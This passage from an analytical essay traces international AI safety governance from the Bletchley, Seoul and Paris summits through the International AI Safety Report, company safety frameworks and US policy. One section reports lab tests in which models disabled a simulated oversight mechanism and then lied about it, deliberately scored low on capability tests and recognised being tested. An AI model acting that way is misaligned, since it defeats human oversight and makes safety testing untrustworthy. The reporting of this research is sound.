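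| "will focus on" | Governments | Identify shared risks; build national policies based on risk | Having no policy on frontier AI at all |
| "have" a responsibility | Developers | Ensure that powerful systems are safe | Releasing a dangerous system, though no test defines one |
| "encourage" | All relevant actors | Be open about plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities | Nothing |
| "should consider" | Countries | The importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | Nothing |
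| "look forward to" | Governments | Meeting again in 2024 | Holding no summit that year |

The strongest verb in the Bletchley Declaration is "resolve". The governments use it four times, always for cooperation, research or talks, and never for testing or restricting a model or passing a law. The declaration has only one sentence on what countries "should" do, which is to consider an approach to regulation that Britain had already announced in its white paper. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, once directly before "act".

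The Bletchley Declaration ends with a list of countries under the heading "The countries represented were". Journalists and officials have called these countries signatories ever since, although none of them signed the declaration as states sign a treaty. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

### What the summit set in motion

To follow through on the promised research, Britain commissioned Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The promised further meetings were also scheduled, with South Korea to host a second summit within six months and France a third about a year later. Governments and developers also agreed to test models together, which addressed Sunak's complaint that developers were marking their own homework more directly than anything in the declaration. To do this testing,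 Britain turned its taskforce into the first AI safety institute, and the United States founded its own.

Bengio's assignment became the *International AI Safety Report*. He and his team published an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025, two short updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026. The interim version and both full editions each came out shortly before a summit. Britain holds the copyright, and its safety institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

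Governments support the report by nominating members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. According to the UK government's notice on the panel, members also promote the findings in their own countries. But the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. They do not recommend policies, and both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of supporting governments. A government that backs the report has therefore agreed to take part in a shared assessment of the danger, but has not necessarily accepted any particular finding.

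### What the scientists found

Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an organization of mostly rich democracies) nominated the panel for the first edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*. China's member was Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council of extinction in 2023, and the American member came from the Department of Commerce. The 96 contributing experts covered topics from fake content to copyright. They cited experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access did. One company had consequently raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium".

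The experts disagreed most about loss of control, meaning situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They broadly agreed that the systems of the time were not capable of this. Over the next several years, some thought it was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

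The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers evidence published before December 2025. By then, several developers had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. It remained unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would still prevent people from building biological or chemical weapons, and whether AI would help cyberattackers more than defenders.

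Bengio and colleagues still concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. They wrote that this would require an AI system to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. They found early signs of such capabilities. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower on tests of dangerous capabilities when told that high scores would restrict their use. Such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or was detected, and the models could not yet carry out long plans without help. But models had also become better at recognizing when they were being tested, so a test before release might miss a dangerous capability. This weakens testing, the main practical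 measure that governments had chosen at Bletchley.

Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may choose measures that don't work if they act early but may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Governments can cite this dilemma either to postpone regulation or to justify it, so the report has strengthened the evidence for the danger but hasn't settled what the duty requires.

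The second edition also has a narrower scope. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks at the frontier, partly because the United Nations was setting up a scientific panel on AI with a broader remit. That panel issued its first report in 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The scientific work that began at Bletchley therefore focused more on catastrophic risk while the summits were widening their agenda.

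### The American withdrawal

The British list of panel members still named an American official in July 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the second of that autumn's updates, reported 30 countries on the panel in November. The February 2026 edition lists 29, omitting the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to support the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a question about the decision, so it is unclear whether the American government objected to the findings or was withdrawing from international projects in general.

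No other country left. China, which Truss had expected to ignore whatever the summit agreed, kept its place on the panel. The Australian government still presents the report on a public page, *International AI safety report 2026*, which it updated in June 2026 and which names Australia's panel member. The report could appear without American support, but it had lost the backing of a critical state. The withdrawal is good evidence that Washington no longer wanted to take part in this joint action, but without a stated reason it is weak evidence that Washington denied the danger.

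The ministers' forewords to the two editions also differed in emphasis. In 2025 the French and British ministers, Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". A year later the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote mainly about trust, growth and public services, and did not mention any particular risk. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, did draw attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to commitments that tie safety measures to them. A foreword commits a minister to little, but these show that host countries could keep supporting the report while describing its purpose differently.

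### Breakthrough or costless wording

The British government, which as host had reason to praise the declaration, called it a "landmark agreement" in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Ritchie and colleagues, writing two years later and critical of British policy in other respects, also use the word "landmark", because all the leading AI nations had for the first time signed a joint commitment to address global risks from AI. Agreement between the United States and China was the hardest part to obtain. Their representatives had worried about different dangers at the Security Council in July, but less than four months later both governments accepted the same sentence on catastrophic harm.

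Supporters also point to the timing. Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) compares AI with the early internet, whose designers gave little thought to security because no conversation like the one at Bletchley took place. Velasco and colleagues add that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems, and that regular summits gave governments and companies deadlines. Their assessment deserves some caution, since Bengio and Yi Zeng are among the co-authors and organizers of earlier summits contributed. In February 2026 the state-owned newspaper China Daily, which has no stake in Britain's reputation, still described the declaration as a landmark that recognized potential catastrophic risks from AI. This is better evidence, because such reports would probably have stopped mentioning the declaration by then if nobody had taken it seriously.

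The table above is the starting point for the argument that governments gave up nothing they wanted to do by agreeing to the declaration's wording. They could keep every promise in it by attending meetings and supporting research, and they set no deadline except the next summit. Kyle, then in opposition, made a similar complaint about Britain when the declaration came out. He demanded binding requirements for companies developing powerful AI, and called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned of risks that "could end our way of life" and then refused to hurry.

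Britain's later actions mostly support Kyle's complaint. In February 2024 the government predicted that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable systems. This went further than the white paper, but ministers still considered the existing approach sufficient for now. Labour won the election that July after promising to bind "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Kyle became the minister responsible, but the new government had not legislated either when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They suggest that it feared losing investment, especially from the United States. If so, Britain accepted the duty in principle but was unwilling to risk a dispute with the companies it would have had to regulate.

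Britain bore most of the summit's political and financial burden. Sunak accepted a public quarrel with his own party to include China, and Britain has paid for a testing institute and for the staff behind the scientific report. Most other governments could endorse the declaration without new spending or changes in the law, so their endorsement is better evidence that they acknowledged the danger than that they accepted a duty to manage it.

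## Seoul, May 2024

Governments met again six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. China Daily reported that Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol, chaired an online session for leaders on the first day, and that ministers met in person on the second. Governments described the danger and their role more precisely than they had at Bletchley, but sixteen companies made the most specific commitments.

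### Four texts

Governments agreed to three texts, which all appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The companies agreed to a separate text, which appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Text | Who agreed to it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the European Union | Cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity; support for safety institutes |
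| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the declaration | The same leaders | Coordinated research on AI safety |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union | Descriptions of severe risks; a plan to identify thresholds before the next summit |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | Sixteen companies, later twenty | A published safety framework from each company before the next summit |

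The leaders came from the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. Their declaration is the least specific of the four texts, referring only to "the broad range of risks from AI". It treats safety as one of three connected goals, whereas Bletchley had been about safety alone. In the annex, the leaders said they aimed to build an international network of research bodies, which became the network of safety institutes.

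China joined none of the governments' texts. Its absence from the declaration is unsurprising, since most of the leaders in that session were American allies and they promised to "protect and promote democratic values". A much wider group backed the ministerial statement, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* immediately noted that China was missing. Brazil and Ireland, like China, had taken part at Bletchley but did not join in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. The total hardly changed, but the group had lost one of the two most important critical states. The Chinese developer Zhipu was nevertheless among the first sixteen companies to make commitments, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, so three Chinese companies accepted more precise duties than their own government had.

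The ministers wrote of "severe" rather than "catastrophic" risks, and described two kinds. A model might help people outside government to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. For the weapons risk, the ministers cited the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons from terrorists and other private groups. This tied the new norm to older and firmer ones. The descriptions are also more useful in practice than the Bletchley Declaration's stronger word, "catastrophic", because a laboratory can test whether a model does these things.

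The ministers recognized "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own countries, and an "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks. These statements were the closest either summit came to saying that states have a duty to manage the risks. A role is weaker than an obligation, and a government could call almost any policy a framework. Still, a minister who had agreed to these statements could not consistently argue later that managing the risks was up to companies alone.

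### The promise on thresholds

The governments' most specific promise concerned thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define a threshold as a predefined point above which additional precautions are considered necessary. They distinguish four types:

- A risk threshold depends on how probable and how severe a harm is.
- A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, together with the protections that would be adequate for it.
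- A red line is a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the protections.
- A training compute threshold depends on the amount of computation that went into training the model.

In the ministerial statement, governments planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate precautions, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would do so "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. The Bletchley Declaration had not promised any specific product by a set date. The wording was still cautious, because an ambition did not oblige governments to produce any proposals. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the result more boldly, saying that countries had agreed for the first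 time to develop "shared risk thresholds", although the ministers had not promised that countries would adopt the same thresholds.

Much of the work that followed went through the OECD. In August 2024 it opened a public consultation, and it later extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October (OECD, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The consultation received 45 contributions, according to OECD (2025), a summary of a meeting of the OECD's expert group. Researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI also ran a survey that autumn. They invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part.

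Schuett and colleagues found broad agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Most respondents also thought that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, that authorities should be able to enforce it, and that companies should disclose when a model crosses it. Respondents did not agree on what else a company should do in that case. They were also divided over training compute, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and over how to justify any particular threshold. Some doubted that thresholds were suitable at all, but the survey included no direct question about this, so it is unknown how common that doubt was.

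When the French summit opened in February 2025, experts were still discussing the basic problems of setting risk thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a panel that it held there with Britain's safety institute. Guests from aviation and nuclear power explained how their industries put numbers on acceptable risk. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Several participants thought that frontier AI could not yet do the same, because there are few past accidents to learn from and the same model has countless uses. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when its thresholds were first discussed. The organizers closed with a list of open questions, including what to do if a model crosses a threshold, and invited people working on them to email.

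The ministers' plan thus led to a consultation, a survey and a panel, but not to proposals agreed between governments. The survey's full results came out in August 2025, six months after the deadline. The lack of agreed proposals certainly has a partly technical explanation. Experts in the survey pointed to the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk and to the limits of existing tests. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because companies had by then written their own thresholds. Anthropic's covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A group of governments could have proposed a similar sentence as a first draft, but they would have had to decide how much danger to accept and explain what they would do to a company whose model exceeded that level.

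### The eight commitments

The companies' text built on a practice that three of them already followed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with help from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists only these three of the sixteen companies as having detailed policies before the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) traces their general form to Holden Karnofsky's "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain protections must be in place. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can accept the same rule, and that governments can later turn a rule that companies have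 tried out into law.

All sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the French summit. The new commitments came in eight numbered paragraphs. The companies also repeated, with small changes, the eight promises that American companies had made to the White House in July 2023.

First, companies will assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should take into account what a model can do, how people might misuse it and how well its safeguards work, and consider tests by independent evaluators or governments.

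In the second paragraph, companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close each model comes to them. They should explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". According to a note, it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.

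Under the third commitment, companies explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behavior or protecting its weights from theft.

The fourth commitment contains the strictest promise in any of the Seoul texts. Companies agree to set out in advance what they will do if a model's risks reach a threshold, and to continue developing and releasing it only if they judge that the remaining risk is below that threshold. If no precautions can achieve this, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Unlike the pause letter, which fixed the point at which development should halt, this commitment lets each company set its own threshold and judge whether its models have reached it, so a company could avoid ever having to stop by setting a very high threshold.

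The other four paragraphs concern how companies carry out the first four. Companies will keep investing in better ways to assess risks and protect against them, and will assign staff, responsibilities and resources to the work. They will report publicly on this work, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, and will share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in the process.

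Another clause, before the numbered paragraphs, turned out to be important. Because the science was still developing, it allowed the companies' approaches to all eight points to "evolve in the future", provided that the companies publicly explained what they changed and why.

### Who kept the commitments

Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, this text contained promises that observers could count. Four more organizations had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The deadline was 10 February, when the French summit began. Nine days later, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that most of the original sixteen had not kept all their promises. Its statement, in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025),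 named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them.

In March 2025 METR (2025) listed twelve published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. The chip maker NVIDIA seems to have published its framework that month, since a March copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still lists it among the companies without one. The updated December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) also lists twelve. So nearly every company that published a framework did so within weeks of the deadline, and no others followed in the next nine months.

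Eight of the twenty had not published a suitable framework. Six of them had published no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts neither as a framework for severe risks. Zhang and colleagues repeated the figure of eight in June 2026, but they relied on METR's list and did not recount independently.

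All three Chinese signatories are among the eight. Chinese companies may not be ignoring the risks, since in December 2024 seventeen of them signed separate commitments under a state-backed industry alliance and promised to assess their models before release. But a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Mistral's failure was more awkward for the summit series, because the company is French and France was the host when the deadline passed.

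Publishing a document is also a weak test of compliance. In December 2025, METR checked which elements each framework contained. The table matches its findings to the commitments only roughly, because METR counted thresholds based on capabilities and the companies' commitments also allowed other kinds.

| Element of the framework | Related commitment | Present in, of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
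| Timing of evaluations | First | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Capability thresholds | Second | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | Third | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | Third | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting release | Fourth | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | Fourth | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Internal or external oversight | Sixth | 12 | None |

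Companies were most willing to describe safeguards and oversight and least willing to say when they would stop. Only six had both capability thresholds and conditions for halting release and development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six are fewer than a third of the signatories, but they include several of the leading developers, whose models matter most for catastrophic risk.

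There is some evidence that frameworks affected what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and protection against misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its framework. The evidence on older promises is less encouraging. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on their public record. The average was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, but companies have good reasons to keep details of their security secret, so they may protect the weights better than this figure suggests.

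### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, which had introduced such policies, also made the most notable retreat from them. It had committed to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate, but the third version of its policy, in effect from February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Zhang and colleagues recount that the company cited collective action problems, meaning that a developer which stops alone is at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. They also quote METR's policy director, who called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He feared that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually and nobody would react. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions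 of Anthropic's policy, 3.1 to 3.4.

Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments depends on how one reads the text. The fourth commitment rules out developing a model whose risks cannot be kept below the company's threshold, and it makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. On that reading, the new policy is a breach. But the clause on evolving approaches covers all eight commitments, and Anthropic did publish the change and its reasons, so it could say it had followed the procedure. The stricter reading seems better, because a promise not to build something means very little if the company can withdraw it by announcement. Even so, a signatory could easily use the clause to stop following the commitments without renouncing them.

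Anthropic justified the change by objecting to stopping unilaterally. It did not deny the danger or argue that dangerous models should go ahead on their merits. Its argument is about when the duty to stop applies, and it points back to government action, since governments can impose the same limit on every competitor at once.

Other signatories revised their frameworks too. By December 2025 OpenAI was using its second version and Google DeepMind its third, and METR found that both still contained conditions for halting release and development. xAI had replaced its draft with a finished framework that had conditions for halting release but not development. If the other companies' frameworks haven't changed since then, Anthropic's revision reduces the number of companies with a full set of conditions from six to five.

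### Why the exact duties fell on companies

The format of the summits partly explains this division of labour. Lucia Velasco argues in *The AI Summit Series* that such company commitments could not have come from a state-dominated forum such as the G7 or G20, because industry has a much smaller role there. Three companies also had policies already that others could copy, whereas governments had no comparable set of national rules to generalize from. Governments could agree more easily on what companies should do than on their own obligations.

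A government can manage a risk by getting companies to make promises, so the commitments do not in themselves depart from the frontier risk norm. Governments delegate much of aviation safety to manufacturers and airlines, but they inspect the results and can ground an aircraft. In Seoul, the companies let their home governments advise them and receive confidential information, mostly "as appropriate", but gave nobody the power to reject a threshold or check whether a model had crossed it. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argues that private companies should not decide alone what is "safe enough", because the risks fall on everyone.

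At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's safety institute that access by late April 2024, the month before the Seoul summit. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and called the company commitments a historic first.

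After the deadline, non-profits such as METR and the Midas Project tracked which companies had met their commitments. The British government's page on the commitments lists the new signatories but no review of compliance. Companies that missed the deadline faced some bad publicity but no official penalty. When eight of twenty signatories can ignore a deadline they agreed with two governments and face so few consequences, other companies have less reason to take the next such promise seriously.

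Mistral and Zhipu owed their frameworks as companies, so their failure to produce them was not a breach by states. The governments' response to the missing frameworks and the fate of their own plan for thresholds are better evidence of their attitude. The companies did better than the governments in one respect, because twelve of them produced the document they had promised, though some were late, while the governments' proposals on thresholds never appeared.

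Frameworks similar to those in the commitments have nevertheless entered law, though the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called the commitments' future an open question after the summits shifted their focus. The European Union's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 calls for such frameworks, and companies can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to one million dollars. New York passed a similar law in December, which takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to three million dollars for repeated violations.

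These rules turn a promise that companies could ignore into an obligation, as Karnofsky had hoped. But the American rules are state laws, passed by California and New York. Of the national governments that met in Seoul, neither Britain nor the United States had a comparable law when Zhang and colleagues wrote. The new rules also leave the hardest decision to developers, as the Seoul commitments did. Under the European code the developer defines its own levels of risk, and under the Californian law it describes the thresholds it uses.

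## Paris, February 2025

France hosted the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The companies' safety frameworks were due on the opening day. The ministers who met in Seoul had also hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for this summit, but they had none. By then France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and given most of its programme to other subjects.

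### A larger meeting with a wider programme

Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from about 30 countries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, which also counts around 100 side events over ten days. The French organizers divided the preparations into five workstreams:

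- Public-interest AI: shared data, tools and computing power for uses that serve the public.
- The future of work.
- Innovation and culture.
- Trust in AI: safety and security, on the basis of scientific consensus.
- Global governance of AI.

Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, was part of one of the five workstreams in Paris. It also came up in the governance workstream, which met for seven months and included 29 states and seven technology companies. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, lists safety frameworks among the many things the group looked at, alongside technical standards and ethics guidelines.

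Safety had even less room at the summit than the list of workstreams suggests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, describes the event in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He writes that participants hastily organized their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while the discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* took place in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a critic of the summit, but CSIS also found that the debate on loss of control took place at side events. It noted that no company presented its safety framework at the main event, where companies showed new products instead.

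The summit's main stage was devoted to investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private money for AI in France, including a very large data centre campus financed by the United Arab Emirates. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for Europe. A group of more than 60 companies and investors pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission promised to add €50 billion.

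### Why France changed the agenda

Macron wanted to show that Europe could compete. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, which suggested that American companies' lead was smaller than it had seemed. Closing the first day, Macron told ministers, entrepreneurs and investors that Europe was back in the race but too slow, and that the European Union should simplify its rules (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He also promoted France's nuclear power stations as a source of electricity for data centres. Von der Leyen said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

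France's other reasons concerned who had been left out of the earlier summits. Only three African countries had taken part at Bletchley, and none had joined the leaders' declaration in Seoul. In Paris, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for access to AI for everyone, especially in the Global South. UN Secretary-General Guterres agreed, saying that power over AI was in the hands of a few, that most developing nations were "out in the cold", and that the world must not divide into AI "haves" and "have-nots". France responded by launching a platform for public-interest AI with Chile, Finland, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. A new foundation, Current AI, received an initial $400 million to pay for public datasets and open tools.

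This agenda made sense for a country with no frontier developer, which has no models to test before release and whose government may reasonably worry more about never getting access to the technology than about losing control of it. That explains why France added subjects, but not why it removed catastrophic risk. A sentence on catastrophic harm would not have displaced public datasets or African participation, and in Seoul the leaders had already combined safety with innovation and inclusivity in one declaration. The wish to attract investors explains the omission better, since a host seeking €109 billion has little reason to draw attention to the technology's catastrophic risks.

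### From Bletchley's text to the Paris statement

The leaders' text is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy with the official list of signatories. The table compares the statement's contents with the matching passages of the Bletchley Declaration.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | Change |
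|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "Potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing | Dropped |
| Frontier models | A separate category with "particular safety risks" | Nothing | Dropped |
| Misuse and loss of control | Special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control | Nothing | Dropped |
| Disinformation | A risk that frontier AI may amplify | A promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" | Kept |
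| Developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | Governments "note" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits | Softened |
| National policies | Risk-based policies, testing tools and public expertise | Safety is one of many questions for a "global reflection" | Softened |
| Shared science | A research network on frontier AI safety | A United Nations scientific panel on AI in general | Widened |
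| Joint action | Cooperation to identify, understand and "as appropriate act" on frontier risks | Cooperation on AI governance in general | Widened |
| Next meetings | Future AI Safety Summits | Four other conferences, none of them in this series | Softened |

The word "risks" occurs once in the Paris statement, in the promise on information integrity. Threats to information integrity were the least catastrophic of the frontier AI dangers that had worried governments at Bletchley, and the only ones they kept in Paris. The signatories did not mention thresholds, the safety institutes or the *International AI Safety Report*, although Bengio's team had published its first full edition less than two weeks earlier.

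The signatories did not deny the danger either. They wrote that harnessing AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety", and they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety, which they would hardly have done if they thought Bletchley had been a mistake. However, they only noted the companies' commitments, and in a diplomatic text, to "note" something is to acknowledge that it exists without approving of it.

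The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes the statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. This reading is generous but fair for a country that had endorsed both, because nothing in the new text cancels them. But other signatories, such as Armenia and Senegal, had endorsed neither, and they accepted nothing about catastrophic risk by signing in Paris. The Paris statement therefore brought the norm no new adherents, although it had more signatories than any earlier statement in the summit series.

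Most of the drafting of the summit statement was finished before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a 7 February note to EU governments, already presented the text as the one to be adopted. A version had leaked by the first morning of the summit, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that it mentioned Bletchley's aims only in passing.

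### Fifty-eight countries, including China

The official list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Reports gave other totals, mainly because the list changed. The first press version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 58 numbered country entries but names only 57 countries, because it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. It also includes 15 organizations, among them the software company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the French presidency had said more countries might sign after the event. The corrected French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), adds Cambodia, lists Estonia once and leaves out the companies and universities.

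Participation was wider than at Bletchley, but less global than the total suggests, because the 27 members of the European Union all signed and make up almost half of the countries on the list. Seven African and four Latin American countries signed, up from three and two at Bletchley. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris, while Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States did not. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several Bletchley countries besides the United Kingdom and the United States refused, but a country's absence from the list does not show that it refused, or why.

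China signed the statement. It had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but joined none of the governments' texts in Seoul. *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, emphasized the public interest and the digital divide. The statement suited Beijing because its signatories reaffirmed their plans for a United Nations dialogue and scientific panel, and China had told the Security Council in 2023 that the United Nations should coordinate the principles for AI. Signing showed that China wanted to take part in this kind of cooperation, but the statement required no opinion on catastrophic risk, so signing did not reveal China's view of it.

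### What a refusal could show

The United States and the United Kingdom had accepted the frontier risk norm at Bletchley, but they refused to sign the Paris statement. Their refusal doesn't show that they had rejected the norm, because the statement contained so little of it. Refusing to sign a text counts against a norm only if the text contains the norm or the government gives the norm as its reason for refusing. A government might also refuse because the text leaves the norm out, or because of passages on other subjects.

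The first of these is a real possibility. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, called on countries not to sign the Paris statement because it found the text vague and unambitious. A norm entrepreneur was therefore recommending the same refusal that the United States and the United Kingdom chose. Whether either government had turned against the norm has to be judged from what else it said and did that winter, looking separately at whether it accepted the danger, a duty on states to manage it, and the need for joint action.

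### The United States

The United States had taken a more important step three weeks before the summit, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. President Biden had signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, and it turned parts of the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry, companies that trained very powerful models had to tell the government about the training, explain how they protected the model weights, and hand over the results of their red-team tests.

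Until the Department of Commerce set a permanent threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report them too. The order defined the models it was concerned with as those that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Governments described the same dangers at Bletchley and in Seoul. Biden also told federal agencies to write guidelines for red-teaming and to have suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers' orders. He gave nobody the power to stop a release, so a company with alarming test results only had to report them. Even so, no earlier American measure had come closer to treating the management of these dangers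 as the state's job.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He did so in a document that cancelled dozens of Biden's measures, so the revocation is only weak evidence of his views on AI in particular. He made those views clearer in a second order on 23 January, in which he described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation, made American dominance in AI the goal, told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, and asked for an action plan within 180 days.

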